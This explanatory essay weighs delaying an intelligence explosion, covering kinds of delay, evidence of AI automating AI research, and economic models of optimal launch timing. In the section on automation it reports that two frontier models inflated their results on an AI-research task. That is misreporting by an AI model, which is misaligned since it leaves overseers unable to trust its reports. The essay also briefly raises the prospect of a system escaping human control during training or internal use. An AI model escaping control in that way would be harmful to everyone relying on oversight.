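# Delaying the intelligence explosion: until a date, until conditions are met, or for good

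## What would be delayed, and the kinds of delay

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Older texts call the result the technological singularity. If the process ran far enough, it would produce superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to delay the explosion for a set number of years, until certain conditions hold, or for good. Critics answer that waiting has its own dangers, or that nobody could enforce a delay. The dispute is partly about whether waiting lowers the risk of a permanent disaster, and partly about what should end the delay.

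### From Good's machine to automated AI research

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

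Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". It adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later case for delay rests on doubts that anyone can meet that condition in time.

The current version of the idea replaces Good's single machine with a workforce of AI systems. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and many others. The paper describes an explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research. Because many copies of an AI system can run in parallel, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers,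 and the effective workforce would grow again as they helped build better successors. According to the summary, the evidence for this is preliminary, and the process would have to overcome diminishing returns to research labour and tasks that resist automation.

Good's argument leaves out those frictions. A machine that can design a better machine provides one step of improvement, but an explosion requires further steps that don't shrink. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares how much improvements in AI speed up AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If the number is 0.8, an improvement of one unit leads to 0.8 units in the next development cycle and 0.64 in the one after, and the total never exceeds five. If it is 1.2, the same improvement leads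 to 1.2 units, then 1.44, and the total grows without limit for as long as the number stays at 1.2.

Two results of that model matter for anyone writing a law on the subject. AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be very fast without self-amplification. The pace of new AI models, which is what outsiders see most easily, is therefore not enough to tell whether AI research has become self-amplifying.

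Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model several such loops. In their models, the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so one low elasticity can hold back the whole loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be strengthening. The paper also allows for AI systems that get better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at much else, in which case a strong loop could still fall well short of superintelligence.

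AI already does a good deal of this work. According to GovAI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The evaluation non-profit METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's central estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can do little to check it, because METR's *Independent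 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's reviewers found most informative.

Full automation looks some way off. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The better attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and both models inflated their results. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that humans are "still central". AI is therefore already helping to develop AI, but it is hard to tell how quickly the human role is shrinking, even with inside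 access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

### The risks on either side of the wait

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) limits the term to threats of extinction, and uses "catastrophic risk" for events that might kill ten million people or more. The wider definition matters here because it includes catastrophes in which nobody dies. If superintelligence is the only way to achieve most of humanity's potential, then never building it might itself be such a catastrophe. This objection to permanent delay depends on the wider definition.

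Waiting trades a risk that recurs every year against a risk taken once. A patient with a dangerous heart condition faces a similar choice. She might die of the disease in any year she lives with it, while the operation that would cure her could also kill her, but only on the day she has it.

Background risk, which some authors call state risk, is the yearly chance of catastrophe while superintelligence does not exist. It includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the misuse of weaker AI systems. Launch risk, also called transition or step risk, is the one-off chance that creating superintelligence ends in catastrophe. The two have different units and are easy to mix up. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure) adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century, which is nearly as large as a launch risk of 10 per cent.

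The patient has a reason to put off the operation only if something improves in the meantime, such as the surgeons' skill. For AI, the corresponding quantity is safety progress, the rate at which launch risk falls while the world waits. If safety progress is zero, a delay that ends in a launch adds background risk without making the launch any safer.

The comparison overstates the benefits of superintelligence in one respect. A successful operation cures the disease, but a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would not automatically end war or pandemics. Anyone who counts lower background risk as a benefit of launching early has to argue for it separately.

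### Relinquishment, and where the three-way division came from

Proposals to hold back technology are older than the current AI companies. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for relinquishment, which meant deliberately giving up technologies too dangerous to pursue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered with a "fine-grained" version, under which society would give up particular dangerous lines of work and keep the rest. Kurzweil admitted that the difficulty was finding a level of granularity that was both feasible and desirable.

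Goertzel (2011) thought in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* that neither version would last. If the United States stopped work on AI, Goertzel argued, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Selective bans would also get harder to enforce over time, because advancing technology lets people do more damage with less money and education.

That argument is about which technologies to give up, and hardly covers how long to give them up for. Goertzel's alternative, the AI Nanny, made duration a separate question. The Nanny would be an AI somewhat smarter than humans that held back further AI development worldwide. Goertzel gave it a mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary, and he assumed that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. In later, more general descriptions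 of the proposal, the Nanny might hold development back until a predetermined time had passed, until predetermined conditions were met, or permanently. These three categories are useful whoever imposes the delay, but a fourth is needed because many real proposals leave the end unspecified.

### Kinds of delay

- A timed delay ends on a date fixed in advance. Lawmakers might ban the training of more capable systems until 1 January 2035, for example, whatever safety researchers have or have not achieved by then.
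- A conditional delay ends when stated conditions are met, whenever that is. The test that must be passed is the exit condition. A complete one says what evidence counts and who judges it.
- An indefinite delay has no end date. Its makers or their successors may lift it one day, or may not.
- A permanent delay is one that its makers mean never to lift. Joy's word, relinquishment, is another name for it.

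In practice, these kinds of delay differ most in what happens when nobody acts. A timed delay expires, so anyone who wants it to continue has to win a new decision. An indefinite delay stays in force, and the burden falls on anyone who wants to end it. Under a conditional delay, somebody has to show that the condition is met, and if the developers have to show it, the delay continues while there is doubt.

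Unlike a delay's other properties, its permanence depends on intention, because no generation can guarantee that a later one will keep its ban. Two treaties with the same wording could differ, one indefinite and the other permanent, if their signatories had different aims.

### Slowing, pausing, and what exactly stops

Slowing the intelligence explosion stretches it out, whereas a delay in the strict sense postpones its start. According to GovAI, the paper on automated AI research proposes, among other measures, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Under such a limit, superintelligence would arrive later than it otherwise would, but development would never stop. After a delay, the explosion may be just as steep as it would have been without one. It could even be steeper if there is an overhang, meaning unused computing power and algorithmic knowledge that build up during the delay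 and that developers can use at once when it ends.

Gideon Futerman, who has written on AI moratoria, instead distinguishes a moratorium from slowing by its purpose. For Futerman, a moratorium is itself the plan for survival. It has to last, so it needs international agreement, strict enforcement against private actors as well as states, and an institution that can adapt when people find new ways to build AI. Slowing gives time for some other plan, such as solving the technical safety problem. It can work through ordinary regulation, liability or cost, one country can begin alone, and each measure helps a little even if the measures together leave gaps.

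On this division, a two-year pause counts as slowing because its purpose is to buy time, even though all work stops for those two years. Futerman objects that the word "pause" blurs these purposes, so that people think either that slowing needs a world treaty or that a lasting moratorium is just a longer slowdown. The objection seems right, because slowing might lead to a moratorium but does not itself build the institutions a moratorium needs.

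A delay could halt deployment, which keeps a finished system from customers, or development, which keeps anyone from making it. The difference matters because an intelligence explosion could happen without a product launch, since the loop needs AI systems at work inside the company that builds their successors. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic were unreleased. Staff who used the most capable of them reported, in informal polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports probably run high, but a ban on releasing those models would not have affected this work.

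Launch risk also arises before release if a system could escape human control during training or internal use, so a halt to deployment would come too late to prevent the escape.

A halt to development also has gaps. Many proposals set a compute threshold, which limits how much computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train an AI system. By itself, such a threshold stops large training runs, but researchers, human or artificial, can still find methods that get more out of runs below the limit, and existing models can keep running. Whether a ban delays the intelligence explosion or only one route to it depends on which of these activities it covers.

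### Hard cases

A ban with no end date and no stated conditions for lifting it is indefinite, even if its supporters want superintelligence eventually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide halt, are roughly in this position. Their hopes do not make the ban conditional, because officials cannot apply a hope as a test and their successors are not bound by it. The ban becomes conditional once a treaty specifies a test and who will judge whether it has been met. An indefinite ban is also not permanent, though critics often attack it as if it were. The objection that humanity would forfeit the benefits of superintelligence forever applies in full to a permanent delay, but applies to an indefinite one only in proportion to the chance that the ban becomes permanent.

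A conditional ban is in effect permanent if its exit condition can never be met, such as a proof that a system will never harm anyone under any circumstances. If the drafters knew this when they wrote it, the ban was permanent from the start. The harder case is a condition that nobody knows whether anyone can meet. A mathematical proof that an AI system will keep its goals as it grows more capable might take thirty years to produce, or might be impossible. Anyone who advocates requiring one is accepting some chance of a permanent delay and ought to say roughly how large that chance is. A condition can also be too weak to cause any delay, for example if a developer can satisfy it by filling in a form.

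A dated ban can become a conditional or indefinite delay if lawmakers keep renewing it. Suppose a legislature passes a five-year ban and extends it three times. Each term is a timed delay, but the kind of delay that the full twenty years amount to depends on how the legislators decide to renew. If they review the state of safety research every five years and renew because it falls short of a known standard, the delay is effectively conditional. If they renew out of habit, it is effectively indefinite. Even then, it differs from a ban with no end date, because somebody has to assemble a majority every five years, and a deadlocked legislature could end the ban by accident.

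## When waiting lowers existential risk

### What lost time is worth

Every kind of delay postpones whatever good superintelligence would do. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how large this loss could be. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, with its roughly ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of postponement. If the inhabitants were simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about 10²⁹.

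Bostrom concluded from these numbers that utilitarians who count all future people equally should put lowering existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of the future's value, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is worth the same, one per cent of its value is equal to ten million years.

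That figure is easy to misuse because it counts only the lost time and leaves out the risks civilisation faces while it waits. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. A utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's argument has a reason to ignore lost time, and should then choose whichever delay gives the best chance of survival, which could be thirty years or no delay at all.

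Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, identified four assumptions behind the argument and found none of them overwhelmingly compelling:

- Value grows in proportion to resources, so that settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
- Existing people are replaceable. If everyone alive died painlessly and a different civilisation carried on their work, that would not be bad.
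- Delay has no effect on how good the eventual civilisation will be.
- Welfare in the far future counts as much as welfare today, which means a discount rate of about zero.

Barnett challenged the third most strongly. If human values can survive millennia of cultural and biological change, it is unclear why people should worry so much about giving AI systems exactly the right values. If human values are fragile, they might not survive a long delay either. This objection is good against waiting a million years but weak against waiting thirty.

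Bostrom had already allowed for weaker versions of the first and fourth assumptions, requiring only that some significant part of what matters grows with resources and that any discounting is slight. But the ten-million-year figure holds only if the discounting is very slight. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the whole future is worth about a thousand years of the present, so one per cent of it is worth only about ten years.

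The second assumption divides people most. Bostrom concedes in his paper that someone who cares mainly about people already alive must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive. He returned to this trade-off in 2026.

### The best time to launch

If lost time doesn't matter, the best launch date is the one with the highest chance of a good outcome. Damon Binder published a simple model of this choice in 2021, in which humanity can build superintelligence whenever it likes. If the launch goes well, humanity achieves its full potential and faces no further risk. If it goes badly, humanity goes extinct.

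Write *d* for the background risk per year and *p(t)* for the launch risk *t* years from now. The chance of surviving the wait is S(t) = e^(−dt), so the overall chance of success is

S(t) × (1 − p(t)).

Suppose that safety research reduces launch risk at a steady proportional rate *r*. Waiting a little longer then adds to the chance of a safe launch at a rate of *rp* a year. It also exposes humanity to the background risk *d*, and what a catastrophe would destroy is a chance of success worth 1 − p. Waiting pays as long as *rp* is greater than *d*(1 − *p*). It stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

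p = d / (d + r).

Suppose, using invented figures, that launch risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold is about 0.9 per cent, and launch risk takes about 29 years to reach it. Waiting that long carries a 3 per cent chance of some other catastrophe, but still raises the chance of success from 80 per cent to about 96 per cent.

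| Background risk per year | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Best delay | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.9% | 29 years | 96% |
| 1% | 10% | 8.7% | 8 years | 84% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.7% | 72 years | 89% |

A tenfold increase in background risk cuts the best delay to eight years and leaves little to gain from waiting. Underestimating background risk can make waiting worse than launching at once. If the world waited 29 years because it believed the first row when the second was true, its chance of success would be about 74 per cent.

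Up to a point, slower safety progress makes the best delay longer (third row), because launch risk takes more time to reach an acceptable level. But with a launch risk of 20 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent, waiting lowers existential risk only if launch risk falls by more than about 0.4 per cent of its value a year. If it falls more slowly, the best delay is zero. A pessimist about safety research may therefore favour either a very long wait or none.

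Several of Binder's simplifications affect how long the best delay is. If a successful launch ended only half of the background risk, only that half would count against waiting, and the best delay would be longer. The model also ignores outcomes worse than extinction. Binder points out that the threshold is a local rule. Launch risk might fall slowly for a decade and then quickly after a breakthrough, and waiting through the slow decade could still be right.

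In this model, if yearly background risk never drops below some fixed positive level, catastrophe is certain in the long run. Humanity should then launch eventually, however dangerous the launch, because launching offers some chance of avoiding catastrophe. Never launching can be best only if background risk shrinks towards zero.

### Why a threatened government launches early

The threshold also depends on who is choosing. For humanity as a whole, *d* is the yearly chance of extinction. A government that fears nuclear attack cares about its own survival, and Binder suggests that it might put its yearly risk closer to 1 per cent, even in fairly peaceful times. In the example above, such a government would launch after about eight years, at a launch risk of 8.7 per cent. The best date for humanity is 21 years later. Because humanity's background risk is only 0.1 per cent a year, the early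 launch gives humanity about a 91 per cent chance of success, compared with 96 per cent if the government had waited until that date.

The government can agree with everyone else about how dangerous the launch is and still go first, because it has more to fear from waiting. A delay that is good for humanity may therefore need to be enforced even against governments that accept the case for it. Reducing their fear of attack would also help, because they would then be willing to wait until the launch was safer.

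Binder also concluded that publishing a safety technique can increase existential risk. This could happen if the technique brought launch risk below a threatened government's threshold but left it above humanity's. But suppose a new technique cuts launch risk from 10 per cent to 8 per cent overnight, and the government launches at once. Without the technique, it would have launched about 16 months later, at a risk of 8.7 per cent. Publication does harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have stopped the launch in those 16 months.

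### Does launch risk fall during a wait?

Binder's model takes the rate of safety progress as given. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, disputed that premise in the September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, advances by trial and error on real systems. A pause would leave researchers testing their ideas on older, weaker systems, and what works on those may not work on stronger ones.

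Belrose argued from history that the field had in effect already been through a pause, because alignment researchers had no capable systems to study before large language models. In Belrose's view, they used that time poorly, producing abstract theory that had little bearing on the systems companies later built.

If Belrose is right, safety progress should slow during a pause. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent a year and halves every five years, as researchers run out of things to learn from the frozen systems. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, the best delay drops from 29 years to about 18, and the chance of success from 96 per cent to 88 per cent. Launch risk stays above about 9 per cent however long the world waits. So a moderate version of the objection makes the best delay shorter and less valuable, but doesn't remove the case for delaying.

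The historical comparison is also weaker evidence than it was. The early alignment researchers were few and had almost nothing to experiment on. During a pause that began in late 2026, researchers could study AI systems that already do some AI research, and could also use them as research assistants. No one knows whether this would keep safety progress going for five years or for thirty.

Another reply is that a moratorium need not stop research. A commenter on Barnett's essay compared it to a ban on nuclear tests that still lets physicists work in laboratories and learn to build better power plants. Experts could keep studying AI systems during the moratorium and approve particular uses as they found them safe. Barnett accepted that a pause gives more time for safety research, but expected diminishing returns. He also thought safety and capabilities research would advance more or less together,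 so it was better to argue about the ratio of spending between them than about how much safety must come first.

I think Belrose's argument is strongest against freezing AI development early.

The need for more capable test systems suggests developing AI up to the last safe point and waiting there, not launching superintelligence sooner. However, nobody knows where that point is, and an intelligence explosion could carry developers past it within months.

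### Faster growth and total risk

Belrose and the advocates of a pause disagree about whether safety improves as time passes or as technology advances. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the second possibility in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that speeding up technology in general usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

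In their basic model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, so total risk depends on how dangerous each level is and how long civilisation stays there. If it has to spend 50 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, then 50 years at a level with 0.3 per cent, before it reaches safety, the yearly risks add up to 20 per cent, giving a survival chance of 82 per cent. If civilisation moves twice as fast, the sum falls to 10 per cent and the survival chance rises to 90 per cent, although the more dangerous period starts 25 years sooner. Stopping for good at either level makes catastrophe eventually certain.

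The economists argue that advanced technology could eventually become safe because rich societies buy more safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up a growing share of consumption to reduce risk. Yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In this model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption diminishes fast enough.

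The effect is small in their illustration. They set today's yearly risk at 0.1 per cent, which gives a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump of ten years' worth of technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year standstill at the same yearly risk would lower it by about as much. If a ten-year delay to superintelligence made the launch even two percentage points safer, the gain would outweigh that loss.

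Their result is also about accelerating all technology at once, including vaccines, pandemic detection and other protective technology. Delaying only superintelligence could let most of that protective work continue. The economists acknowledge this limit and give an example in which safety measures improve with time, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that example, enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain for a world that might otherwise have survived. Many advocates of delay believe something similar about AI, that safety work takes calendar time and capabilities are advancing faster than safety.

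Launch risk is closer to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat separately as transition risk, where the danger comes from developing a technology and not from having it. Here the effect of speed depends on an exponent, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed of development halves the time it takes, but multiplies the risk per year by 2^ζ:

- If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel and speed makes no difference. Jones, whose work comes up below, implicitly assumes this. It resembles Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger sooner doesn't change the odds.
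- If ζ is 2, yearly risk quadruples while the time halves, so total risk doubles.
- If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers total risk.

The exponent is probably above 1 for an intelligence explosion, because human overseers could not speed up to match it. Automated safety research might bring the exponent back down. If all the risk is transitional, stopping development altogether is the safest course, even where slowing down would not help.

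Faster development gives a good government a reason to take stricter precautions. The economists find that this somewhat widens the range of cases in which speed lowers risk. But their formula assumes that one precaution can cover many dangerous projects at once, as wastewater monitoring does for pathogens, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself. They call the overall effect ambiguous and expect that other plausible models would not show the same tendency.

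The later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), describes a risk-minimising rate of growth, which is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, adds that faster growth increases transition risk if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The risk-minimising rate is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any background risk. 2PM takes this as a case against technological pauses in general, but it is a much weaker case against pausing one technology, since the economy can keep growing without superintelligence.

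Critics doubt that wealth brings safety. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that a 2020 version of the model made consumption the source of risk, when the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism. A comment on an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raises the harder problem that states that fear conquest may keep building dangerous technology however rich they become. The model has a single planner, so it cannot represent Binder's threatened government. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion, and an arms race might well be such a failure.

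### Trading survival against growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much existential risk is worth taking for faster growth. In the model, society switches AI on for a chosen number of years and then switches it off. Each year that AI is on brings extra growth and some risk of extinction. The economist Houlden explains the model for non-economists in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*.

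People should run the AI until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, reaches the ratio of yearly growth to yearly risk. Surveys in the United States put a year of life at about six times average consumption. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, the ratio is ten, so people should keep running the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times what they consume. If the risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is five, which is less than people already value a year of life, so they should never switch the AI on.

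The stopping point comes sooner when extra consumption loses its value faster. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the 1 per cent case gives 40 years of AI and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If welfare instead has a ceiling, a standard version of the same calculation gives four and a half years and a risk of about 4 per cent. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, similarly find that tolerance of existential risk is very low when the value of consumption diminishes quickly, almost regardless of how much growth AI brings.

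The choice of utility function matters most if AI produces unlimited wealth. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is then acceptable. If welfare has a ceiling, wealth alone cannot justify much risk, but longer lives can. In one of Jones's examples, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who discount their own futures at 1 per cent a year should accept an extinction risk of up to about 25 per cent.

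Houlden made two changes that bear on delay. The first let the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 per cent growth and 1 per cent risk, this cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. The second allowed a pause for safety work before deployment. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent reduced welfare in most cases, because it postponed the growth. It helped only if extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger safety gain. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27 per cent.

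Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, and originally got five years in one case, 13 in another, and no pause when the value of consumption diminished quickly. In August 2025 Houlden disclosed a coding error that had produced a local optimum instead of the global one. With the error corrected, some pause is best in cases where the original table shows none. Houlden left that table in place, so anyone who cites it will understate the case for pausing.

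These results are about welfare, and a pause that lowers welfare by postponing growth could still lower existential risk. A pause can also raise both welfare and existential risk. Houlden found that society always chooses to run AI for longer after a pause, because each year of use has become safer. In Jones's basic model with logarithmic utility, cutting the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent extends the best period of use from 40 years to 51, which raises the total risk of extinction from 33 to 37 per cent.

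## How long existing people should want to wait

Jones and Houlden weigh the risk of extinction mainly against economic growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs it against death from disease and old age. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could lead to medicine that prevents most of those deaths. He counts only the interests of people already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view, and leaves future generations for later work. In the forum discussion of the paper, he added that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it might be part of a better one.

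### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

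(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

The limit depends on how much life a successful launch would add, and for whom. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it added the full 1,360 years but only one person in ten got the treatment, the limit would be about 77 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure doesn't count against waiting a few years, because the model's only alternative to launching now is never launching. The model also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years, and few people would gamble their own lives on that basis. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it could be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" because of this model. He had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

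### The best delay

Bostrom then allows the world to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The delay that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

- *t\** is the best delay in years.
- *p₀* is the launch risk today, here the chance that a launch would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress. If launch risk falls by a fraction *g* of its value each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).
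- *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match a life expectancy of 40 years.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400.

Under the formula, people who want to live as long as possible should launch once the risk of being killed has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, that threshold is 18.6 per cent, whatever the starting risk. A risk of 20 per cent takes about eight months to fall that far, and a risk of 50 per cent takes a little over nine years.

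When only existential risk counted, the best delay from the same 20 per cent was 29 years. The whole difference comes from the yearly chance of death. With *m₀* at 0.1 per cent and *m₁* at zero, Bostrom's formula becomes Binder's rule from the previous section and gives the same 29 years. Bostrom's 2.5 per cent includes deaths from cancer and heart attacks. These hardly affect humanity's chance of surviving, but for the people who die during the wait, they are as final as death from a failed launch.

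Bostrom's rate of 2.5 per cent a year is also too high for a short wait. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but at 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom spreads the risk of dying evenly over people's remaining lives, when most people now alive will die decades from now. The lower rate is a better guide because the choice of launch date depends on how many people die during the wait.

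| Yearly chance of death | Launch when risk reaches | Best delay if risk is 20% today | Best delay if risk is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's rate) | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.75% (current deaths) | 6.0% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% (extinction only) | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

All three rows assume safety progress of 10 per cent a year. The delays in the middle row are somewhat too long, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, correcting the death rate lengthens the wait from months to around a decade, without giving any weight to future generations.

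The best delay also depends on how fast safety improves. For an initial launch risk of 50 per cent, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give no delay if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent, and 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent. The basic model gives delays of decades only when the launch is very likely to fail and safety progress is slow but not negligible. If the risk is 99 per cent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

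Getting the date exactly right adds little to life expectancy. With a 20 per cent risk and the death rate Bostrom assumes, waiting the optimal eight months instead of launching at once raises it from 1,120 years to just under 1,121.

### Discounting and caution

People may care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which makes the best delay longer. Discounting removes most of the value of the centuries that a successful launch might add, but little of the value of the nearer years that a failed launch would take away. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

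If life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, the best choice when the risk starts at 20 per cent is again to launch at once, even with discounting. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

Caution about gambling with one's life favours waiting. Bostrom models this caution by taking a person's discounted years of life, adjusted for quality, and raising the total to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Doubling the total makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would turn down a coin flip between doubling that total and dying at once, and would want at least a 60 per cent chance of doubling it.

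With discounting, a doubling of quality of life and this degree of caution, the best delay is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent and 8.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent. The risk at launch is still about 18 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the picture. But this version puts no ceiling on the value of a longer life. In Jones's model, a ceiling on welfare sharply lowered the risk that people should accept for extra wealth, and a ceiling on the value of a longer life would have a similar effect here.

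### A short pause once the system exists

The discussion so far assumes that launch risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would fall fastest just after developers build a system they could launch. Researchers could then study the real system instead of weaker ones, and use it to help with safety research. They would solve the easier problems first, so progress would later slow.

His two-phase model separates the years before such a system exists from the pause that follows. In his scenarios, launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then 25 per cent a year for one year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that. Launch risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years of the pause. Some of the scenarios assume that it falls by 5 per cent a year before the system exists, and at that rate the same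 reduction would take more than 12 years.

If the system exists today and progress in the five-year stage is 5 per cent a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best pause of 3.6 months for a launch risk of 5 per cent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years for 80 per cent. These are exactly the points at which Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down, so we can infer little from them about how long a real pause should be. The model does support waiting while safety improves quickly and launching at some point after it slows, depending on how much risk is left.

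Bostrom gives reasons to expect an early burst of safety progress but does not measure it. If there were no burst, and launch risk started at 20 per cent and fell by 5 per cent a year throughout, his basic formula would give no pause.

If developers can also choose how quickly to build the system, existing people often do best when developers hurry and then pause. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose launch risk is 20 per cent today, the system is ten years away, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. Without hurrying, developers would launch after 10.3 years at a risk of about 8.3 per cent. If they could build the system at once, the best plan would be to pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10.5 per cent.

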